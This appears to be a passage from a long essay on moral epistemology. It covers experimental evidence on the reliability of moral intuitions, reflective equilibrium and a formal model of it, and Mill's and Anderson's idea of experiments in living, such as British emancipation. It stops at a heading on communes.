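Some counterexamples are still strong enough to justify rejecting a theory. Average utilitarianism says the best outcome has the highest average wellbeing. It implies that adding people in slightly less agony to a world of people in agony would improve that world. The theory's supporters did not intend this implication, and people are confident that adding miserable lives is bad.

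Beckstead thinks many moral errors are shared. People in the past were confident and badly wrong about slaves, women, religious dissidents and many others, and some of the best philosophers agreed with them, including Aristotle, who defended slavery. Beckstead infers that we probably make similar mistakes, and should therefore give more weight to our prior beliefs, such as background theories and hunches about which moral theories are probably true. But the hunches come from the same people as the intuitions, and Beckstead says that judgments about general principles are also less reliable than most people believe. For example, a bias against foreigners could make a theory that favours compatriots seem plausible from the start.

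### The calibration problem

Scientists find an instrument's bias by testing the instrument on something they already know about. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, critics could ask whether flaws in the telescope had produced them. In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, Cummins (1998) notes that the proper answer was to point the telescope at something of known size, shape and distance. Cummins thinks philosophers can't test intuitions this way because they have no independent access to the right answers.

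In *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Irikefe explains why, on this view, the obvious ways to calibrate intuitions fail. Experts' intuitions need calibrating too. Cases on which everybody agrees are useless as a test, because everybody passes. A complete and well-supported moral theory could supply the answers, but anyone who had one would no longer need intuitions.

Irikefe replies that eyesight would fail the same test. An optician who checks a patient's vision with a chart relies on their own vision. We can compare what we see with what we touch, but nobody has calibrated touch independently either. This is a good reason to reject Cummins's standard as too strict, but it doesn't show that intuition is as well supported as sight. Sight and touch work differently and could easily have disagreed about where an object is, so their agreement is some evidence that both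 are accurate, whereas moral intuition has no obvious equivalent of touch to check it against.

The philosopher Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues proposed a less demanding method. Researchers could test an instrument on the part of its range where they know the answers, and use a theory of how it works to extend the result to the rest. Astronomers had to do this with the telescope, because they could check its image of a tower on earth but not its image of mountains on the moon. Weinberg and colleagues doubted that philosophers yet knew enough to do the same with intuitions.

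Irikefe is more hopeful. He argues that people reliably recognize kindness and cruelty in daily life, and that they use the same skill on philosophers' cases if the cases are realistic enough, which would exclude stories about people who split in two, for example. Irikefe cites a study in 23 countries, in which roughly 70 to 90 percent of participants gave the answer most philosophers give about a man whose belief is true only by luck. But that study tested judgments about knowledge rather than morality, and agreement doesn't show that the judgments are accurate. Everyday moral judgments are also a doubtful starting point, because slavery was part of everyday life for the people who approved of it.

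### Testing philosophers

Researchers can find some errors in moral intuitions without knowing the right answers. If people judge the same act differently because of something that plainly doesn't matter, such as the order of the questions, at least one of the judgments is wrong.

Many of these experiments use trolley cases, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of such cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

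Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the order effect in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and one other case, either pushing a man or dropping him through a trapdoor. When Switch came before the push, 24 percent rated the two acts as equally bad, compared with 45 percent when it came after. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. About 700 people contributed to each average, so noise can't explain the one-point gap.

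Expertise in ethics didn't reduce the effect of order. Among philosophers who specialized in ethics, 26 percent rated their two cases as equally bad when Switch came first, and 56 percent did when it came second. This shift was bigger than among the other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance. Half of all the participants were told to think about other versions of each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but order affected them just as much.

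The participants also chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease that would kill 800 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Among philosophers, 32 percent took the gamble when the options described how many people would "be saved", and 79 percent took it when the same options described how many would "die".

One defence of these answers is that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect whenever it appeared. But people who had already seen the opposite wording in a similar problem answered differently from people who had not.

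The order of cases has had less consistent effects on philosophers' endorsement of general principles. In the 2012 experiment, 62 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the cases in one order and 46 percent after seeing them in the other. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a 2021 guest post on Daily Nous, says that later studies have confirmed the order effects on philosophers' judgments about cases.

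### How many judgments change

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, asked how often framing changes a person's moral judgment. In one experiment, participants read about a man who lies to sell a faulty car. Of those who first read a version in which the buyer was a stranger, 88 percent judged it worse to cheat a friend, compared with 66 percent of those who first read the version with a friend. Demaree-Cotton took the 22-point difference as the chance that the order determined a person's judgment, which leaves 78 percent of judgments unchanged. Across the studies that found an effect, an average of 80 percent of judgments were unchanged.

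Demaree-Cotton was answering the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that framing makes intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support. Sinnott-Armstrong gives 55 percent as an example of reliability that is too low, and Demaree-Cotton thinks 80 percent may be high enough.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object that a difference between two groups does not show how many individuals would change their minds. Some people might switch in the opposite direction and partly cancel out the others. In the car experiment, the share who would have answered differently could be from 22 to 46 percent, so Demaree-Cotton's 80 percent is an upper limit.

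In *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested the same people under different frames and concluded that the results strengthened the case against some moral judgments. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) adds that framing can change how strongly people hold an intuition without changing their verdict.

McDonald and colleagues pooled data from 146 experiments, which had 49,564 participants in total. Describing the same outcomes positively or negatively shifted answers by half a standard deviation on average. Correcting for unpublished studies reduced the average shift to 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the estimates came from versions of the disease problem. Demaree-Cotton had left out the original version of that problem because participants say what they would choose, not what is right.

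These experiments mostly use dilemmas, which researchers pick because they are hard. Outside ethics, wording has less effect on strongly held opinions, so it probably has little effect on the judgment that torturing a child is wrong. But even if wording affected nobody's judgments, that would not show that the judgments were right, because framing experiments detect only errors that differ between the two versions. If people undervalue foreigners' lives by the same amount whether the question says "saved" or "die", the comparison won't show it.

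### Stable and widely shared judgments

Asking people the same moral questions twice gives a rough estimate of the noise in their judgments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people judge six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. On average, 49 percent of the ratings changed, and 14 percent crossed the scale's midpoint. Two incompatible judgments of the same act can't both be correct, so the switches reveal some errors, but people who gave the same answer twice could have been wrong both times.

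The same problem arises when people around the world agree. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected answers from 70,000 people through a popular website for *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020). They added Loop, a case in which the trolley goes onto a side track, where one person's body stops it from reaching the five. On average across countries, 81 percent of people accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but about a third of the participants were young, college-educated men, who may be more alike across countries than their compatriots are. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this research, participants in another study judged Switch more acceptable than Footbridge in all 45 countries surveyed.

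The level of acceptance varied much more than the order. Awad and colleagues found that people accepted the sacrifice less often in countries where it is hard to replace old friends with new ones (a correlation of 0.67 for Switch). Earlier studies had found that people distrust someone who endorses such sacrifices. Where friends are hard to replace, people may therefore avoid expressing that view, or even holding it. If so, the survey partly measured social pressure, which could distort everybody's answers in the same direction.

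Awad and colleagues suggest that the universal order comes from basic mental processes rather than local customs. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they gave no evidence for this. Even if Awad and colleagues are right, the shared processes might detect a real moral difference or lead everyone to the same mistake.

### Debunking

A debunking argument tries to show that an intuition is a mistake by explaining where it comes from. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 2005 that because people could kill one another only at close range for most of human history, they would have evolved a strong aversion to killing by hand, but not to killing with a railway switch. The psychologist Joshua Greene had found in brain scans that cases like Footbridge produced more activity in areas associated with emotion. Both saw this as a reason to distrust the intuition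 against pushing the man and to give more weight to the number of lives saved.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment gives this argument some support. Pushing the man got an average rating of 5.3, dropping him through a trapdoor 4.5, and diverting the trolley 3.7. So about half the gap between pushing the man and diverting the trolley disappears when nobody has to touch him. The rest could reflect the distinction in the doctrine of double effect, because the trapdoor, like the push, uses the man's death as a means, while diverting the trolley does not.

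In 2009 the philosopher Selim Berker replied to Singer and Greene that the science cannot support their conclusion without a moral premise. Brain scans and evolutionary history can suggest that people respond to physical contact, but not that physical contact is morally irrelevant. Its irrelevance is a moral judgment, and they seem to need an intuition to support it. Beckstead similarly argues that calling any way of reasoning a bias partly means saying that people ought not to reason that way.

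Berker is right that the argument needs a moral premise, but it also needs a factual premise about what people are responding to, which they often can't identify by introspection. About six in ten philosophers in the 2015 experiment said that it made no moral difference whether someone did harm in a personal, face-to-face way. Anyone who thinks that but learns that contact makes the push seem worse to them has a reason to correct their judgment. The experiment gives no such reason to someone who thinks contact matters, and it doesn't discredit the distinction between means and side effects, which many participants endorsed.

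Sharon Street's 2006 evolutionary argument applies to value judgments in general. Early humans who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not such care was right independently of human attitudes. If evolution took no account of independent moral truths, our intuitions would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. Evolution might instead have favoured people who could detect those truths, but Street thinks this is the worse explanation, because caring for children helps them survive whether or not the parent has grasped a moral truth. People can correct their intuitions by reasoning, but they would have to reason from other value judgments that evolution shaped in the same way.

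Street concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things, not that nothing is valuable. On this view, a person could still be wrong about what follows from their own values. But people who believe in moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes can't use the evolutionary argument only against intuitions they dislike. Singer exempts impartial concern for everyone's wellbeing, which evolution would not obviously favour over concern for relatives. But a theory on which people should reduce suffering also needs the judgment that suffering is bad, and that judgment has an obvious evolutionary explanation. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit an intuition, it would discredit this one too.

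## Reflective equilibrium and what coherence shows

People can check their moral intuitions against each other, even though they have no list of right answers to check them against. Reflective equilibrium is both a method for doing this and the state the method aims at, in which a person's judgments, principles and background beliefs fit together. Philosophers who propose a moral principle and then try it out on examples are usually following some version of the method.

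The idea comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked in 1955 what justifies the rules of inference. Nobody can prove the rules of logic without relying on rules of logic. Goodman answered that a rule is justified if it fits the inferences people accept, and an inference is justified if it fits the rules. People amend a rule when it permits an inference they can't accept, and give up an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this is circular but considered the circle virtuous.

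A gambler could reason in the same circular way. He might believe that tails is due after five heads in a row, and adopt the rule that long runs tend to end. His rule fits his inferences, but anyone can show that he is wrong by tossing a coin a few thousand times and counting how often tails follows five heads. It is much less clear what could serve as a similar test in ethics.

### The procedure

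The philosopher John Rawls named the method and made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It has five steps.

1. Collect considered judgments, which are moral judgments made in conditions thought favourable to judging well.
2. Propose principles that would account for them.
3. Work out what the principles imply, for new cases as well as old ones, and look for conflicts.
4. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, revise one of them.
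5. Repeat until nothing needs changing.

In his encyclopedia entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, the philosopher Carl Knight summarizes Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment. The person judging should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also excluded hesitant judgments. Considered judgments can be general, such as the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust, and even the firmest are only "provisional fixed points".

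*Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium* (Rechnitzer, 2022) reconstructs a 2008 paper by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson as an application of the method. Thomson begins with the principles that a person must let five people die if saving them requires killing somebody else, and that a person must not kill five people if they can kill one instead.

| Case | Starting judgment | What the principles imply |
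|---|---|---|
| A judge could frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters killing five hostages | Must not | Must not |
| The driver of a runaway trolley could steer it away from five people and towards one | Must | Must |
| A bystander could divert the trolley in the same way (Switch) | May | Must not |
| A bystander could push a man into the trolley's path (Footbridge) | Must not | Must not |

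The principles treat the driver and the bystander differently because a driver who does nothing kills five people, whereas a bystander who does nothing only lets them die. The principles therefore conflict with Thomson's judgment about Switch. She could have dropped the principle against killing one to save five, as she had in an earlier paper, but then she would have needed another explanation of why the judge must not frame anyone. She could also have changed her judgment about Switch straight away. Rechnitzer thinks this would have been unjustified at that stage, because the judgment was strong and the only argument against it was that it didn't fit the principles.

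Thomson instead considers more cases. Suppose the bystander can also turn the trolley onto himself. Thomson judges that he must not turn it onto the workman to avoid dying, but that he may let the five die rather than sacrifice himself. She adds principles to cover both judgments.

She then returns to the bystander with only two options, and asks what he would have done if he had also had the third. If he would not have given his own life, he can't decently make somebody else die for his good deed. If he would have, he still can't demand the same of the workman, who is no more obliged to die for the five than anybody else. Either way, he must not divert the trolley. Thomson therefore gives up her starting judgment about Switch, which now conflicts with several others that seem just as secure.

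Rechnitzer adds a final round that replaces most of the accumulated principles with a single general one, that duties not to harm people outweigh duties to help them. This leaves three principles, which are consistent with all the remaining judgments.

Most people in the 42-country survey accepted the sacrifice in Switch, so the method has led Thomson away from the common view. Rechnitzer defends the change but denies that Thomson reached an equilibrium, because Thomson had not compared her view with its rivals and never defends the distinction between killing and letting die on which it depends. The philosopher Frances Kamm has also objected that states sometimes draft soldiers to face dangers that the people drafting them would not volunteer to face. If Thomson agrees that this can be permissible, she has another conflict to resolve.

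### Where evidence can enter

Thomson's reconstructed argument uses only cases and principles. A person who fits principles to their starting judgments, making only minor corrections, reaches a narrow reflective equilibrium. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method in a 1979 paper, defended a wide version. In a wide equilibrium, the person has also considered rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories about matters such as human psychology, economics and the role of morality in a society. Ideally they would consider every relevant argument, which Rawls doubted anyone could do.

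Facts can matter to a wide equilibrium by correcting a belief behind a judgment, as when someone opposes cash aid only because they expect recipients to stop working. They can also show what a judgment responds to, such as the physical contact in the Footbridge case.

Findings from psychology and economics can also count against a principle. If psychologists found that parents can't care as much about strangers' children as about their own, that would count against a principle requiring them to do so, but only for someone who thinks moral principles should be ones people can live by. The finding about contact also needs a moral premise. Evidence can therefore change an equilibrium a great deal, but only through other value judgments that the person already accepts.

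Surveys of public opinion could supply some of the judgments. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* argues that the public's judgments about cases are better material than philosophers' because commitment to a principle hasn't influenced them. Using the public's judgments would remove that source of bias, but not biases that the public shares.

Background theories add support for a principle only if they have some independent support. Knight gives the example of someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle of justice that says so. This person defends the principle with two further theories, that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and that nobody is really responsible for their choices. Together the theories support the principle, but the person counts the original conviction twice if it is their only reason for denying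 responsibility. An argument about free will from physics or neuroscience would avoid this, because it would not depend on anyone's view of poverty. Daniels made such independence a requirement of wide reflective equilibrium, in which the background theories must favour the principles on grounds partly independent of the judgments that the principles were designed to fit.

### A formal model

Critics have long complained that the method is too vague to rule anything out. The philosopher Richard Foley said it amounts to advice to consider everything relevant and resolve conflicts however one thinks best. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), Beisbart, Betz and Brun answered with a model that a computer can run.

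In the model, a person's judgments are a set of sentences, and a theory is a set of principles together with everything they imply. A score rates each combination of judgments and theory:

score = (a × account) + (s × systematicity) + (f × faithfulness)

The weights a, s and f add up to one. Account measures how well the theory matches the current judgments. It equals 1 − (D/N)², where N is the number of questions at issue and D is the sum of the penalties. Each judgment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to D, and each implication of the theory on which the person has no view adds 0.3. Faithfulness uses the same formula, but the penalty is 1 for each starting judgment that the person has dropped or reversed, and new judgments add no penalty. Systematicity is higher for theories that imply more from fewer principles, and a theory with one principle gets the full score of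 1.

Beisbart and colleagues try the model on seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the denial of 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the denial of 4. In one run, the person starts by accepting 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is inconsistent because 2 implies that 4 is false. The computer first holds these judgments fixed and looks for the theory with the best score, which is sentence 1 on its own. It then holds that theory fixed and looks for the judgments with the best score. The person now rejects 2, keeps 3, 4 and 5, and also accepts 1 and the denial of 6. The scores use weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

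| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting judgments, with sentence 1 as the theory | 0.948 | 1 | 1 | 0.982 |
| Revised judgments, same theory | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.998 |

Once the other judgments match the theory, rejecting sentence 2 raises account by 1/49 and lowers faithfulness by 1/49. The person should therefore reject it if account has the larger weight, and keep it if faithfulness does. The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights. They don't say what the weights should be. One option they mention is to pick whichever weights give the most plausible results, but choosing them that way would already rely on something like reflective equilibrium.

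The process always stops, because no step can lower the score and there are only finitely many combinations of judgments and theories. From 500 random starting points, 95 percent of runs ended with the highest score available. In three-quarters of those, the theory implied all of the person's judgments and nothing else, which Beisbart and colleagues call a full equilibrium.

### Whether people who start apart converge

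Even one person may be able to reach several equilibria. When the simulated person starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7, a theory based on sentence 1 and a theory based on sentence 2 get the same score. The two theories contradict each other, and the computer chooses between them at random.

Later simulations tested how common this is, using 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments and two random starting points for each. Among the starting points that led to a full equilibrium, 77 percent led to only one. Two starting points, representing two people, led to the same equilibrium less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, 27 percent led to the same one.

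The simulated people did move closer together, however. When both people in a pair reached a full equilibrium, their judgments were compatible 7 percent of the time at the start and 31 percent at the end. In simulations that covered every possible starting point for a smaller number of argument sets, the roughly 870 starting points in a typical set led to only about 22 different equilibria. So the method rules out a lot, but in every set of arguments, each sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and denied in another.

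In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model and found it surprisingly hard for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even when every member reached an equilibrium. Real people might converge more easily than either model suggests, because they can argue with one another, or less easily, because they disagree about far more than seven sentences.

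Convergence in the later simulations is also weak evidence that anyone is right. The simulated people's views moved closer together even though the sentences they considered were placeholders with no content, so there was no moral truth to find. They most likely converged because they all preferred simple theories with many implications, and few such theories were available. Real moral philosophers share that preference, so some of their agreement could have the same cause.

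### Starting from bad judgments

Brandt's more serious complaint was that if a person's convictions have no credibility to begin with, making them consistent produces only a coherent set of fictions. He asked why one such set should be better than another. Peter Singer objected in 1974 that if the right theory is the one that fits considered judgments, people with different judgments will have different right theories.

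Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made the point more forcefully in 2010 by imagining a person who sincerely judges that everyone is morally required to kill someone at random occasionally. This person could be calm, well informed and disinterested, and so satisfy all of Rawls's conditions. If the judgment survives reflection, it will be part of the person's equilibrium, and the method seems to count it as justified.

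A defender can reply that the judgment in favor of random killing probably wouldn't survive reflection. Somebody who holds it presumably also thinks that their own murder would be bad and that people need good reasons for hurting each other. Reflecting on these judgments could change their mind completely, which the wide version allows. This is a fair reply for real people, because almost everybody has many judgments that condemn random killing. But the reply depends on what else the person believes, and Kelly and McGrath can imagine somebody whose other judgments are consistent with this one.

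Another response is to restrict which judgments people may start from. Rechnitzer's version requires at least some of the final judgments to have independent credibility, meaning credibility that doesn't come from fitting the theory. Kelly and McGrath suggest that the starting judgments must already be justified. That requirement would exclude the random killer, but the method would then contribute much less, since something else would have to establish which judgments are justified.

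Knight once wanted to exclude judgments that contain logical or factual errors, but now doubts even that. He objects to the stricter demand that starting judgments be justified, pointing out that people can have little evidence even for moral judgments they hold firmly. He also worries that strict entry rules exclude useful judgments. Someone on the far right may feel some pull towards equality without much confidence in it, and a rule that admits only confident judgments would discard the belief most likely to improve the rest. Knight reports in his encyclopedia entry that most defenders of the method think standards of justification should emerge from the reflection instead of being fixed in advance. This is consistent, but it means that the judgments of the killer in Kelly and McGrath's example would help determine what counts as justified.

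### A way of deciding what to think

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes two uses of reflective equilibrium. It can describe the moral outlook that a person or group already has, or it can help a person work out what to believe. Scanlon thinks that the second use is the important one and that reflective equilibrium is the only defensible method for it.

This weakens the objection about multiple equilibria. If two people reflect carefully and still disagree, each may have done as well as anyone could with the judgments they had. Rechnitzer says that equally plausible positions are equally justified, and that people should give up their position if they find a more plausible one. If what is valuable depends on people's attitudes, as Sharon Street holds, neither person need be mistaken. But if there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, and the two people contradict each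 other, at least one is wrong, and neither can tell who from the coherence of their own beliefs.

It also means that the method is not a test in the way a policy trial is. A county commissioner who reaches an equilibrium about guaranteed income has found out what she thinks, all things considered. A trial can then show that her forecast was wrong, whatever she thinks, but within the method only another of her own judgments could show that her outcome weights were wrong.

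In *Practical Equilibrium*, Eggleston (2010) accepts that reflective equilibrium is a basically sound way to decide what to think about morality, but wants to change how a theory must fit a person's intuitions. On the usual view, the theory should imply them. Eggleston would also accept a theory that approves of the person's having them.

According to utilitarianism, for example, whether an act is right depends on its effects on everyone's wellbeing, so it could sometimes be right to punish an innocent person. Most people find this appalling, and many philosophers count it as a failure of the theory. But a utilitarian could argue that it is good for judges to feel certain that punishing the innocent is always wrong, because judges willing to make exceptions would make too many. If so, utilitarianism implies that the intuition is false but that it is good for judges to have it, and for a judge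 this would be enough to reconcile the theory with the intuition.

Whether judges with this intuition do less harm is a factual question, so practical equilibrium gives evidence a further role. But each theory approves of intuitions by its own standards. A theory that required random killing could approve of the intuition that random killing is required, since people who had it would kill more often. Practical equilibrium is also more permissive by design. Any theory in harmony with a person's intuitions under the usual method stays in harmony with them under Eggleston's, so his method can't exclude Kelly and McGrath's killer if the usual one doesn't. Critics might add that a belief can be useful without being true, and that a theory that recommends a belief while implying that it is false has not explained why the belief seemed true.

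### Errors that fit together

Suppose a woman believes that everybody's suffering matters equally, and also that her government should save one citizen before ten equally needy foreigners. Reflective equilibrium is good at exposing such conflicts, which people can go years without noticing. Unless she finds a relevant difference between the two groups, she has to give up one of the beliefs. The conflict doesn't determine which one, and if she is surer of the belief about her government, she may decide that foreigners matter less.

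Her neighbour has always thought that foreigners matter less, both in general and in every particular case, so the method has no inconsistency to correct. Evidence could still help if his view rests on a factual mistake, such as believing that people in poor countries get used to hunger. Otherwise, further reflection may only make his view more systematic. That would raise his score in the formal model, which has no term for whether his judgments are true.

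## Mill's experiments in living

Living differently may show people that their beliefs are wrong, even when those beliefs all fit together. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society should leave room for "different experiments of living", in which people try a way of life and discover in practice what it is worth.

Mill's case for experiments in living extends his case for free speech. He argued that people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths, so they need to hear opinions that conflict with their own, and that they need different ways of living for the same reason. He treated custom as presumptive evidence of what other people had learned from experience. But their experience may have been narrow, they may have misread it, or their conclusions may not suit someone with a different character. Mill expected only a few people's experiments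 to improve on established practice, but thought human life would stagnate without those few.

Mill held that experimenters must act at their own risk and that society may stop them if they harm others. He also had a reason for allowing experiments that does not depend on what anyone learns from them. He argued that people develop their judgment by making choices, as they develop their muscles by using them, so somebody who merely copies a good life does not exercise their own judgment.

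### Competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill proposed a test for comparing two pleasures. One is more valuable than the other if all or almost all who have experienced both clearly prefer it, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is also higher in quality. If the experienced judges disagree, the majority decides.

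Mill was sure that people who have known both kinds of life prefer one that uses their intellect and imagination to one that does not, even if the first brings more discontent. A fool may disagree, but he has known only one of the two. Mill also pointed out that such questions can't be settled any other way than by asking people with experience of both. To find out which of two pains is worse, for example, we have to ask people who have felt both.

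One objection is that some people love poetry at 20 and prefer drinking at 50, although they know both. Mill replied that such people had lost the capacity for the higher pleasure before they gave it up. That may be true of many of them, but this reply also lets him disqualify judges who disagree with him. Suppose 100 people have known both pleasures, and drinking wins by 55 votes to 45. If Mill excludes 20 of the drinkers, poetry wins by 45 to 35. The exclusion would be fair if he had some sign of lost capacity other than the preference itself, for instance that poems which once moved these people no longer do. He would also have to check the poetry lovers, since some may have lost the capacity to enjoy drinking.

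Judging ways of life by majority preference is hard to reconcile with *On Liberty*, where Mill says that a life, like a pair of boots, has to fit the person. If 70 of 100 people who have lived in both a city and a village prefer the village, the other 30 need not be mistaken. Their experience may show only what suits people like them.

### The experiment on Mill

Mill's father educated him on the principles of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ in amount but not in kind. Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, treats this upbringing as an experiment whose result counted against Bentham's conception of the good.

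Mill writes in his *Autobiography* (1873) that from the age of 15 he wanted to reform the world, and that he expected this goal to keep him happy for life because nobody could ever fully achieve it. In the autumn of 1826, aged 20, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at once. He realized that he would not, and became severely depressed.

Within about six months Mill was moved to tears by the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel, in which a boy whose father has just died promises to take his father's place in the family. He began to recover, though he had several relapses, some lasting many months. In the autumn of 1828 he read Wordsworth's shorter poems, and the depression gradually left him for good.

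| What Mill had expected | What he observed | What he came to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Working for reform would guarantee him a happy life | The thought of complete success gave him no joy | People find happiness only by aiming at something else |
| Praise, blame, reward and punishment would attach lasting pleasure to the good of others | The habit of analysis had worn the feeling away | Education has to cultivate the feelings as well as the intellect |
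| Better laws and living conditions were almost all that people needed | He feared that pleasure would fade once there was nothing left to struggle for, but Wordsworth gave him a pleasure that did not depend on struggle | A person's inner life is among the main necessities of wellbeing |

Mill never stopped believing that happiness is the goal of life, but Anderson thinks the experiment also undermined Bentham's account of what happiness is. On Anderson's reading, the higher pleasures are more than agreeable sensations, because a person who feels them is recognizing something as beautiful or noble. A theory that considers only the amount of pleasure leaves out this recognition.

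A follower of Bentham could accept everything in the table. Bentham's theory correctly implies that Mill's life was going badly in 1826, when he had no pleasure, and that it improved when poetry gave him more. On this view, the experiment refuted only his father's prediction about which education would make a child happy.

Anderson argues that a conception of the good also has to work for the person who lives by it. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, quotes the standard that it must be "personally compelling" and able to explain and resolve the person's predicament. Bentham's theory did badly by this standard because Mill already believed that caring about other people would make him happy, but believing it did not make him care.

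Even so, a true theory can be unhelpful. Trying hard to fall asleep keeps some people awake, but they may still need sleep. A theory can also be helpful and false. Mill compared his mood in 1826 to that of Methodist converts when first convinced of their sin. A convert who finds that faith explains the misery and ends it has met Anderson's standard, but Mill would not have accepted this as evidence for Methodism.

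Mill's experiment did not rule out other explanations of his breakdown. Mill says he was already in "a dull state of nerves, such as everybody is occasionally liable to", so his low mood may have caused his loss of interest in reform rather than resulted from it. Or he may simply have been exhausted after spending about a year editing a huge mass of Bentham's manuscripts.

The recovery is just as hard to interpret. It began more than a year before he read Wordsworth, and depression often lifts with time. Mill tried other remedies, including Byron's poems, which made him feel worse, but he read Byron at his lowest point and Wordsworth when he was already better. His friend John Roebuck, a fellow reformer who had no such crisis, admired Byron and had little use for Wordsworth. Perhaps the education failed Mill because of his temperament. Mill also wrote his account about 25 years later, long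 after he had adopted the theory it supports.

### Free labour after slavery

A person living alone cannot test a principle about how people should treat one another. The American philosopher John Dewey wanted societies to test such principles by acting on them. In *Democratic Experiments*, Fuerstein explains that Dewey regarded value judgments as hypotheses. To judge something worth pursuing is to predict that pursuing it will relieve some dissatisfaction with the way things are. The prediction has to hold up when people know what the thing involves, what it takes to get it, and how it affects everything else they care about.

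Anderson applies this idea to the abolition of slavery. Before emancipation, many people in Britain assumed that freed slaves would work only enough to feed themselves, and that the economy would suffer. According to Fuerstein's summary of Anderson's account, wages turned out to be enough to keep people working, and industrialization made prosperity less dependent on plantation labour. Slavery could have been more productive and still wrong, but the failed prediction counted against the belief it had largely rested on, that black people were naturally lazy. Many people had used that belief to justify treating black people as inferior.

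The British experiment at first tested something well short of freedom. When Britain abolished slavery in 1834, it made the former slaves "apprentices" for four to six years. Griffith-Hughes (2003), in *A Mighty Experiment*, describes this period as meant to turn them into wage workers. EuropeNow's *Damon’s Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* reports that field workers owed 40.5 hours of unpaid work a week. That left them a little over 30 hours of a normal plantation week to work for pay.

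Apprenticeship ended early, in 1838, and many freed people in Jamaica left the plantations to farm for themselves. The colonies' economies faltered in the 1840s. Gabriel (2023), in *The Experiment and Its Challenges*, argues that black West Indians, by asserting their rights as workers, forced American abolitionists to reconsider what would count as success. A planter who counted tons of sugar could call emancipation a failure. A woman who now worked fewer hours for the planter and more on her own land could call the same result a success. (The sugar figures are also a poor test of emancipation alone, because in 1846 Britain began to remove the tariffs that had protected its colonies' sugar.)

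Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, compares Jamaica with Haiti and the United States. Many employers and officials in these countries thought free labour meant regular work on somebody else's plantation, but many freed people wanted land and control over their own time. In Haiti they resisted governments that tried to keep them on the plantations, and in the American South many refused to work in gangs under an overseer. Anderson argues that these disputes shaped how people understood freedom and partly corrected racist views of black people. In all three countries, the disputes produced more freedom than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have.

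If the planters had run the experiment alone, they would have chosen the outcome to measure and blamed any failure on the workers' character. Consulting more planters would not have corrected the error, because they had similar interests. In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, Anderson (2015) argues that philosophical arguments, including appeals to the Golden Rule, largely failed to overcome such biases in America, and that organized protest and black people's own demands did more to overcome them.

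Experience was not enough by itself either. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes the slave trader John Newton, who was deeply religious but at the time had no moral scruples about his work. Newton knew far more about slave ships than most of the people who campaigned against them, yet he came to look back on his work with horror only after abolitionists had seriously challenged the trade.

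It is hard to say how much the experiments themselves changed people's minds. American defenders of slavery cited Jamaica's falling sugar crop as proof that emancipation had failed, and slavery in the United States ended through war.

Fuerstein thinks that acting on a moral belief can also change people's feelings, because new laws bring them into new relationships with one another. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in schools, despite massive opposition that faded only over many years. US support for same-sex marriage likewise spread after a series of victories in courts and legislatures. But people can get used to bad arrangements as well as good ones. Most white Southerners had come to accept segregation after their states imposed it. Most of the black Southerners it harmed could not vote, so the experiment did not meet Fuerstein's requirement that everyone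 affected have political rights and a real part in public life.

### Communes

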